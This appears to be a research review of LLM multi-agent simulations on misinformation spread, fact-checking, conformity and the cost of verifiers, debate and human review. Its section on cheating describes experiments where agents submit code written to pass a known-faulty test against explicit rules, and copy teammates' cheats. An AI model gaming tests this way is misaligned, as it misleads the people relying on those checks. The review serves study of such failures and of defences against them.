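Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Large Language Model-driven Multi-Agent Simulation for News Diffusion Under Different Network Structures*. They used 288 to 300 agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaging about 12 connections each. The agents formed a random network, a scale-free network in which a few agents had far more connections than the rest, or a network in which brokers linked tight clusters. The best-connected agent received one of five false political stories, which then spread for seven simulated days.

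The researchers tested three countermeasures. In the first two, a program acted once 10% of agents had received the story. It either told recipients that the story was false or blocked well-connected agents with outgoing or open personalities. The third was to ask agents to add a comment whenever they shared the story.

In all three networks, blocking significantly reduced the share of agents that forwarded the story. Accuracy labels did so in the random and clustered networks but not in the scale-free one, perhaps because its most connected agent had already passed the story on. Comments had no significant effect in any network, and some agents shared the story to ask their friends whether it was true. Li and colleagues report curves and significance tests but do not say how large the reductions were, and they did not compare the simulated spread with human data. The model they used is also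 several generations old.

*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) later tested newer models and more forms of fact-checking. Each run started with 50 agents in a scale-free network and added up to two more at each of 40 steps. One post in ten was false. In third-party fact-checking, a separate language model reviewed five posts per step by default and removed those it judged false with at least 90% confidence. In community fact-checking, agents wrote notes on doubtful posts and rated one another's notes. A hybrid version combined the two.

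The table shows the number of shares, likes and comments that false posts received, with their share of all such reactions in brackets.

| Fact-checking | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 149 (2.3%) | 12 (3.4%) | 38 (3.3%) |
| Third-party | 736 (4.8%) | 374 (5.1%) | 349 (2.5%) |
| Community | 125 (1.3%) | 35 (3.0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Hybrid | 395 (2.9%) | 249 (3.4%) | 12 (0.1%) |

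Liu and colleagues conclude that all three forms suppress misinformation, but these counts don't support that for third-party checking. Under it, reactions to false posts rose with every model, and their share of all reactions rose with two of the three. Community notes left the smallest share with all three models, although the improvement with GPT-4o was only 0.4 points. Some comments may have criticised the posts, so a reaction doesn't necessarily mean adoption.

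In the Claude runs, the third-party checker correctly identified no false posts, yet reactions to true posts rose from 1,120 to 13,508, so removing false posts can't explain the increase. The agents' instructions differed between versions, which may have made them more active. Chance may also have contributed, since the counts appear to come from one run per setting.

The third-party checker's reported detection rates probably overstate how many false posts it caught. With web search and ten posts per step, it reportedly found 90.0% of false posts, but there were 42 false posts, and no whole number out of 42 gives 90.0%. The rate fits 18 out of 20, and the same 18 fits the reported 51.4% of flagged posts that were false (18 out of 35). The rate probably leaves out posts that the checker never reviewed or couldn't decide on. If so, it caught about 43% of all false posts (18 out of 42), close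 to the 44.9% that GPT-4o agents caught with community notes.

Liu and colleagues compared their agents with people by giving 204 agents the profiles of 204 survey participants and showing both groups the same 30 posts. The numbers of likes and comments did not differ significantly, but people shared slightly more. This suggests that the agents' average reactions to a feed are realistic, but it does not show that stories spread among them, or that they respond to fact-checks, as they would among people. In the simulation, false news did not travel faster than true news, although it does among people. The researchers think this is because safety training makes the models reluctant to share doubtful claims.

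*Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (Maurya, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used an auditor only to measure errors. The study passed ten news articles down 21 chains of 30 GPT-4o agents. Each agent rewrote the text in the style of a persona, such as a young parent or a medical expert. After every rewrite, the auditor asked ten factual questions and counted how many the text no longer answered correctly. The researchers called a chain's result "propaganda" if it had lost more than three answers on average.

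When all agents in a chain had the same persona, 66 of 210 combinations of chain and article (31%) reached that level. When the personas were mixed, 179 (85%) did. In the worst chains with a single persona, most of the loss came suddenly, between about the fifth and ninth rewrite. Each agent saw only the previous version, so an expert late in a mixed chain usually had no way to restore what an earlier agent had dropped. The auditor never corrected anything, so the experiment did not test a defence. It also counted a missing fact the same as a false one, so a short, accurate summary could qualify as propaganda. Maurya and colleagues did not compare the chains with human data.

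*Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) lists newer simulations in which language models spread and correct misinformation, with a limited budget for each side. In two of them, the audience is a set of numerical opinions that follow a fixed rule, so these two reveal little about how agents would interpret a correction.

### False beliefs among agents

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation closer to a population of working agents. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories, and searched a simulated web to which they could add articles. A few agents, called fabricators, promoted one of 540 invented claims. Honest agents that accepted the claim wrote articles supporting it, which other agents could then find and use as evidence.

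Up to 96.0% of honest agents accepted the fabricators' claims. Acceptance hardly fell after the fabricators stopped, because their articles and the other agents' memories remained. Acceptance also stayed high when honest agents published nothing, so it did not depend on their articles.

Countermeasures reduced acceptance from 84.4% to as little as 27.8%. Refutations of the specific claim and corrections by the platform worked better than general precautions. Becker and colleagues found that a general warning helped debating agents a great deal, but those agents could draw on their training, which is little help with a newly invented claim.

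Agents can also hold one another in a position that few of them would choose alone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed each of 50 agents what all the others thought and asked it to choose between two opinions. For nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion was close to

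½ × (1 + tanh(s × (m + b)))

Here m is the first opinion's lead, from −1 if no agent holds that opinion to 1 if every agent does, s is the strength of conformity, and b is the model's own preference for the first opinion. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

Suppose s is 2 and b is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only 6% of the time. The group then settles with more than 96% of agents holding the second opinion, which they would be less likely to choose on their own.

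De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their minds. In one case, 35 of them moved a group of 50 to the other opinion, and the group kept that opinion after the 35 left. The paper's summary refers to a small number of manipulators, but 35 is large relative to a group of 50. On another question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

The same equation gives a rough estimate of how many fixed correctors a group needs. In the example above, if agents treat correctors like any other agent, five correctors would leave the 50 agents stuck and six would free them. A population of 1,000 would need about 110, because the result depends on the share of correctors, not their number. Real verifiers could do better by giving evidence, which these agents never received.

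Giving an agent the role of verifier may achieve little by itself. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,560 simulations in which 48 agents judged medical statements, such as whether a drug treats asthma. Assigning agents different professional roles hardly changed how much they agreed, whereas replacing some of the general models with models trained in fields such as medicine or chemistry changed it a great deal. However, the researchers compared agreement rather than accuracy.

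Jamshidi tested a complete defence at several sizes. The reproduction number in the table is an estimate of how many further adoptions a false claim causes. False claims sustain themselves when this number is above 1.

| Agents | False claims, no defence | False claims, defence | Reproduction number, no defence | Reproduction number, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.4% | 5.7% | 0.89 | 0.68 |
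| 6 | 11.8% | 7.2% | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 13.9% | 8.3% | 1.19 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 15.7% | 9.6% | 1.31 | 0.96 |

The defence removed about 39% of false claims at nearly every network size, but errors spread more as the network grew. If the trend from 9 to 12 agents continued, the reproduction number with the defence in place would pass 1 at about 14 agents. Based on the model of spread, the trend would not necessarily continue if each agent read a fixed number of others.

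### Cheating that agents copy

The largest set of experiments concerns agents' conduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

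Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total, and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. The total counts each agent once per round, so the 2,292 agents in the network experiment account for 9,167 of it.

That experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without a label showing whether it had passed. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later.

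The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 other agents that were free to choose, so most of the 11% must have started elsewhere. A separate test suggests one source. When the record showed six honest teammates whose correct code had failed, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. The effect also depended on the task, as none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. That number matches four of the 12 networks, so the planted cheat apparently did not spread at all in a third of them.

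The smaller experiments give stronger evidence about cause, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. When the shared record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but its rejections often failed to stop other agents from copying them. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, 59 (34%) cheated too, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

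### Why a rejected cheat still spreads

An agent that copies a false figure is usually trying to get the right answer. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), each agent in a team saw part of a story, and the team pooled what its members knew. A majority reached the truth in 72.5% of runs, but in only 14.2% when one member lied. The other members had no better evidence on the point the liar misrepresented, and having it would have served their goal of finding the truth.

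Vaid's agents had the rule against cheating, and they could copy the code without believing anything false. The record gave them a method that worked. Marking a figure of $71.2 billion as wrong removes the reason to use it, especially if the right figure stands beside it, but when a cheat is marked as rejected, its code stays visible and can still pass the faulty test. The 34% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents would adopt a false claim that a verifier had rejected.

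The result counts against showing rejected work to the rest of a team. A safer arrangement would return it to its author and keep a copy in a log that other agents don't read, which is roughly how Xie and colleagues' layer handles false claims. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats stops them from spreading. Removing them would not stop agents from inventing their own. In teams told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before anyone had seen a teammate's work.

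Other agents also need to know what the problem is. A chat message from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and repeating the rule, worked well if it came before the cheat was accepted. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did when it had been accepted. In a team with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A note placed above the honest agent's code in the record had almost no effect. In the networks of 256, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them.

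Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on. They found an even stronger effect in teams of six and in chains of agents, where a short warning about such ideas in an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune to them.

Clearing an agent's conversation may also help, because cheating carried over mainly through the full conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

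### How large the tested populations are

*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes a much larger population on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and lists more than 2.8 million of them. Researchers can observe agents there, but the network is not a controlled test of a defence.

| Study or system | Agents in one population | What the agents did | Defence that varied |
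|---|---|---|---|
| Jamshidi | 3 to 12 | Answered factual questions | A combined defence, on or off |
| Maurya and colleagues | 30 in a chain | Rewrote news as different personas | None |
| Savcisens and colleagues | 48 | Judged medical statements | None |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 50, plus agents with fixed opinions | Chose between two opinions | Number of fixed agents |
| Liu and colleagues (MOSAIC) | 50, growing to at most 130 | Played social media users | Form of fact-checking |
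| Vaid | 256 | Solved programming problems | Warnings |
| Li and colleagues (2024) | 288 to 300 | Played social media users | Labels, blocking and comments |
| Anthropic's second Fermat team | 1,000 | Wrote a computer-checked proof | None; Lean checked every proof |
| Moltbook | Over 2.8 million registered | Posted and commented | None |

No experiment with hundreds of working agents appears to have varied the share of verifiers, the agents' access to sources or how long they kept memories. De Marzo and colleagues' experiment with fixed agents comes closest to varying the share of verifiers, but those agents offered no evidence and the questions had no factual answer. For larger populations, the effect of a given number of verifiers is calculated rather than measured.

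### A fixed number of verifiers in a growing population

These counts assume that each message has one sender and one reader. If all N agents write to one another in each round, they send N × (N − 1) messages. If each agent reads one message from each of four others, the total is 4 × N. If a supervisor sends each worker one message and receives one back, the total is 2 × (N − 1). The table shows these totals and, in brackets, the share that ten verifiers could check if each handled 20 messages per round.

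| Agents | Everyone reads everyone | Each reads four others | One supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 (100%) | 24 (100%) | 10 (100%) |
| 50 | 2,450 (8%) | 200 (100%) | 98 (100%) |
| 256 | 65,280 (0.3%) | 1,024 (20%) | 510 (39%) |
| 1,000 | 999,000 (0.02%) | 4,000 (5%) | 1,998 (10%) |

A defence that checks every message in a team of six can therefore miss almost all errors in a population of 1,000, even with equally good verifiers. If the verifiers choose messages at random and stop 80% of the errors they see, checking 5% of messages lowers the chance that an error is adopted by only 4%. Halving that chance in the network where each agent reads four others would take 125 verifiers checking a total of 2,500 messages per round.

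When every agent reads every other agent's messages, adding more verifiers of this quality can't stop an error from spreading. Even if they checked all 999,000 messages, they would miss a fifth of the errors. At the adoption rate Xie and colleagues fitted for their codeword, each carrier would still pass the error to about 74 others in the first round. The population would need fewer connections or a much more reliable check.

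Checking takes less work if each agent sends the same text to all its readers. A thousand agents then produce 1,000 texts per round, however many others read them, so 200 checks cover 20% of them. One check on a supervisor's announcement can protect 999 workers. Even then, the share of texts that a fixed number of verifiers can check halves each time the population doubles. Coverage stays constant only if checking capacity grows with output, as it did in the Fermat project, where the agents ran Lean on their own proofs.

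## What the checks cost, and what the same computing could buy

A check uses tokens, because a model has to reread each message and often search for evidence. It also delays the next agent. It can reject correct work, or leave gaps in the output, as Singh and Pawar's handoff checks did. A defence should be compared with what else the team could have done with the same computing budget.

### The price of the last few points

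Xie and colleagues measured the tokens and time used with their claim-tracking layer, which gives each claim a status before the next agent reads it. In the table, a run counts as successful if its final output is usable and free of the planted claim. Tokens and seconds are averages for successful runs only, and the last column compares each defence with the one above it.

| Defence | Successful runs | Tokens | Seconds | Extra tokens per extra point of success |
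|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 12,749 | 92 | |
| Low-intervention | 88% | 21,227 | 150 | 150 |
| Balanced | 91% | 30,844 | 180 | 3,200 |
| Strict | 93% | 57,610 | 218 | 13,400 |

Returns diminish quickly as the policy gets stricter. Moving from the balanced to the strict policy raises the success rate by only 1.4 points before rounding, and each point takes about 19,000 extra tokens. Over 100 runs, that is about 2.7 million extra tokens for one or two more successes. The same tokens would cover about 126 more runs under the low-intervention policy. The strict policy therefore makes sense only where one contaminated report would do a lot of damage.

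Averaging token use over successful runs alone understates how many tokens weak defences use per success. If failed runs use as many tokens as successful ones, self-review uses about 40,000 tokens per success and the low-intervention policy about 24,000. With the filter that replaces suspicious messages with placeholders, only 11% of runs succeed, so it uses about 181,000 tokens per success.

The value of a stricter policy also depends on the framework. In AutoGen, the balanced policy uses about as many tokens as the low-intervention one, probably because a mesh has few hubs to verify. In LangGraph, it uses as many as the strict policy. An extra 24,000 tokens in LangGraph raised success against the first disguise by 27.5 points, but an extra 26,000 did not improve success against the second.

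All these runs contained a planted claim, but most runs in ordinary use would not. Runs without a defence averaged 7,365 tokens in a separate test, so the low-intervention policy adds roughly 14,000 tokens per run. If one run in 20 contains an error that the layer would stop, the layer uses about 280,000 extra tokens for each error it stops.

### Teams and single agents on similar budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. They tested 260 configurations of up to nine models on six sets of tasks, and gave teams and single agents the same maximum total number of steps. In the first kind of team, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In the second, a supervisor divided the task, checked the parts and combined them. The third used debate, and the fourth used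 a supervisor plus some direct contact between agents.

Single agents averaged 7.2 turns per task, independent agents 11.4 (58% more) and supervised teams 27.7 (285% more). Kim and colleagues describe this overhead as message exchanges, but their formula counts turns, and the independent agents exchanged no messages. With the same token budget, more turns leave fewer tokens for each. At the reported average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, a single agent has about 670 tokens per turn and a supervised team about 170.

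The budgets were probably not equal in every respect. Single agents and supervised teams had almost the same average success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), but single agents had three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The supervised teams must therefore have used more tokens in total, perhaps in reading one another's messages.

Results varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, a supervisor raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. A question about a company splits naturally into news, filings and operations, which agents can research in parallel. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, independent agents lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams invented unnecessary subtasks. Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

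Gains from using a team of agents tended to vanish once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. On software engineering tasks, where single agents succeeded 52.2% of the time, all four kinds of team did slightly worse. But debate helped a little on office tasks, where single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time, and adding a supervisor worsened results on command-line tasks, where single agents succeeded only 34.4% of the time. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, because it is the ratio of two regression coefficients, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

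The study reports error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a supervisor. Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from tokens in the agents' execution traces, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The figures can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed 53.4% of tasks and a team could fail at most 1.9 times as often. For failed tasks, Kim and colleagues put amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for supervised teams.

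Even that smaller difference doesn't measure the effect of checking alone, because the supervisor also divided the work and combined the results, and nobody did either for the independent agents.

### More answers and a vote

The independent agents in that study did not vote, so it did not test one of the simplest alternatives to a team, which is to ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies of agent teams. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat a single answer, the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with a vote instead. Teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than votes and other baselines with matched resources.

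In one of the nine studies, single answers were right 67.0% of the time. A vote among five agents' initial answers was right 74.7% of the time, but accuracy was only 71.5% after the same agents debated. The debate therefore used more computing than the vote and gave a worse result.

A vote among five is also a lenient opponent, since a debate uses far more tokens. For K agents and T rounds, the number of separate answers that the same tokens could buy is

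K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one question and answer. If the question and answer are equally long, r is 0.5, and a two-round debate among five agents costs as much as 20 separate answers.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested debate among three agents over three rounds with 23 small models. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of four tasks, but it had no lead over a vote among nine answers, and the vote won by 2.3 points on commonsense questions. With r at 0.5, the debate would have used as much computing as 15 answers, so the comparison with nine answers favoured debate. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) matched the token budgets at six levels and found differences between −0.40 and +0.67 points, none clearly different from zero.

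By contrast, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports top scores of 68.7% for voting, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for a mixture of agents, in which models build on one another's answers in layers. Each score is the best from many settings, so the comparison favours methods with more settings to vary. The mixture also used five models, so some of its lead may come from their variety.

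The best alternative to debate depends on the model. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested three small models on two sets of hard questions, and in all six combinations of model and question set, a method that used less computing beat debate. On general knowledge, Qwen scored 60.7% with debate, using 17,401 tokens, and 66.7% with one longer, more careful answer, using 619 tokens. On arithmetic, the longer answer lowered Ministral's score from 24.7% to 18.7%, while revising answers in isolation raised it to 48.3%.

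In most of these tests, all agents saw the same question and had no outside sources. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that exchanging messages in this situation cannot add information about the answer, although it can help a model use the information it already has. For example, twenty agents that have not seen the company's filing cannot find the $63.1 billion figure by voting. The results are therefore evidence against debate, but not against grounding.

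### A verifier or a stronger model

Developers usually judge a verifier by how much it improves another model's answers. If the verifier runs on the stronger model, much of that improvement may come from answers it could have written itself. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) tested this on 48 pairs of open-weight models. Each model answered alone, then reviewed its partner's answer and rewrote it where necessary.

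When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics, accuracy rose by 33.2 points, but Qwen alone would have scored 6.4 points higher than the pair. Of the 96 combinations of author and reviewer, only nine beat the stronger model working alone, and eight of these had the weaker model as reviewer.

| Use of the two models | Cost relative to the stronger model alone | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
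| Stronger model reviews weaker | 2.8 times | −3.0 points |
| Weaker model reviews stronger | 2.6 times | −1.6 points |
| Program picks one of two independent answers | 1.9 times | +1.2 points |

Reviewers lost accuracy because they followed the answers they were reviewing. On questions that the stronger model answered correctly on its own and the weaker one got wrong, the reviewed answer was right only 40% of the time. One task required a list of all prime numbers up to 31. Llama's list stopped at 29. Qwen had produced the full list on its own, but as a reviewer it wrote down the correct limit of 31 and then copied Llama's incomplete list.

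Telling the reviewer to commit to its own answer first did not help. The program in the last row avoids the problem because neither model sees the other's answer. It chooses between the two answers using figures such as each model's confidence in its words, and it must be trained on questions with known answers. A simpler, untrained rule that picked the answer with the higher average confidence scored 3.7 points below the stronger model alone.

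All the models were fairly small, and most ran without extended reasoning. The reviewers also had no sources, unlike a verifier that opens the filing. But the result suggests that any team planning to add a reviewer could first run a small test by giving the reviewer's model the whole task and seeing how it does.

A strong verifier can save money when its verdicts are much shorter than its own solutions would be. In *Variation in Verification*, GPT-4o did as well checking a small model's solutions as it did solving the problems itself, and it wrote 193 tokens per problem instead of 483. Those counts exclude the small model's tokens, and the small model wrote 64 solutions for each problem, so this saves money only if that model is very cheap to run. The test covered only 181 mathematics problems of similar difficulty.

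### How much to check

A filter that rejects bad answers needs other answers to choose from. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a system that makes N attempts, filters them and submits one of the accepted ones at random. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. The chance of submitting a right answer is

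(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Suppose 40% of attempts are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Then a, the share of attempts that are both right and accepted, is 0.36, and s, the share accepted, is 0.54. With one attempt, the system succeeds 36% of the time, below the 40% it would reach without a verifier. With two attempts it succeeds 53% of the time, and with four, 64%, close to its limit of 67%, the share of accepted answers that are right.

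Iyengar found the same loss in real data from a coding agent. With one attempt per task, a filter lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1% by rejecting correct work. The best policy was no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter filter for four or more.

Iyengar also compared one judge's verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, drawn from a pool of eight models. On difficult science questions, the extra verdicts raised success by 1.2 to 4.8 points. On a set of mathematics problems, they made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. The maximum number of checks was never the best policy.

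*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) found that written verification was worthwhile only with larger computing budgets, and that the number of solutions should then grow faster than the number of checks on each. The exponents Iyengar quotes from the paper imply that a budget ten times as large should go towards 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks per solution.

Checking a few well-chosen steps can work as well as checking them all. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested a coding agent on 500 tasks, with a verifier that chose between several possible next actions. With the verifier used at every step, the agent solved 76.0% of tasks at 2.32 times the normal cost. With it used at 4% of steps, the agent solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost. The 0.6-point difference is only three tasks, so the main finding is the saving. The study's final method raised the score from 75.47% to 77.20%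 and added 9% to the cost.

Targeting also helped in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), which describes a way to build artificial websites for training agents. With a single verifier, 70.4% of the practice tasks were feasible. Using verifiers that directed later checks to the most likely kinds of defect raised the share to 87.4% with nearly the same number of tokens.

### When output outgrows checking capacity

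People are often the last check, and their capacity doesn't grow with the number of agents. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) consider reviewers who must approve every change that agents make to a company's software. As long as the reviewers can keep up, an approval means that somebody has understood the change. Once the agents' output exceeds the reviewers' capacity by a large enough factor, the reviewers still approve changes but no longer understand them. The argument is conceptual, with no measurements or estimate of that factor, and Romanchuk and Bondar limit it to decisions that are irreversible or expensive to get wrong.

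Suppose agents propose 400 changes a day, of which 20 are faulty, and two reviewers have 400 minutes each. A careful review takes 20 minutes and finds 80% of faults, so they can review 40 changes this carefully. Or they can spend two minutes on each of the 400 changes and find perhaps 5% of the faults. A program can rank changes by risk, for example by whether they affect payments or lack tests. Assume the 40 changes it ranks riskiest contain 12 of the faults, and the top 30 contain 10.

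| Policy | Faulty changes examined | Faults found per day |
|---|---|---|
| Glance at all 400 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Review 40 at random | 2 | 1.6 |
| Review the 40 riskiest | 12 | 9.6 |
| Review the 30 riskiest and 10 others at random | 10.3 | 8.2 |

Targeted checks find six times as many faults as random ones, but only because the ranking is good. If the ranking were no better than chance, targeted checks would find 1.6 faults, the same as random ones. If the agents began making a new kind of fault that was ranked as safe, targeted checks would miss it, and the reviewers would have no sign of the change. Krishnamaneni's voting example has the same weakness, since checking only close votes misses the cases where shared evidence has misled everyone.

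The mixed policy finds 1.4 fewer faults a day in order to guard against this. Over 20 working days, its random checks cover 200 low-risk changes and should find about four faults. If they find ten, the ranking probably needs attention. Four is a small number, though, so a modest increase could go unnoticed for months.

Adding automated tests may leave reviewers understanding less of the code, but it doesn't necessarily let more faults through. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that tests make the problem worse because reviewers then look at the test results instead of the code. But if tests caught 15 of the 20 daily faults and reviewers approved everything else unread, five faults a day would get through, compared with 10.4 under the best policy in the table.

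The tests can't supply a person who can answer for a particular change. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making someone responsible for a whole batch of changes or a whole system instead. Random checks suit that role because they let the person estimate how many faults a batch contains without understanding every change in it.
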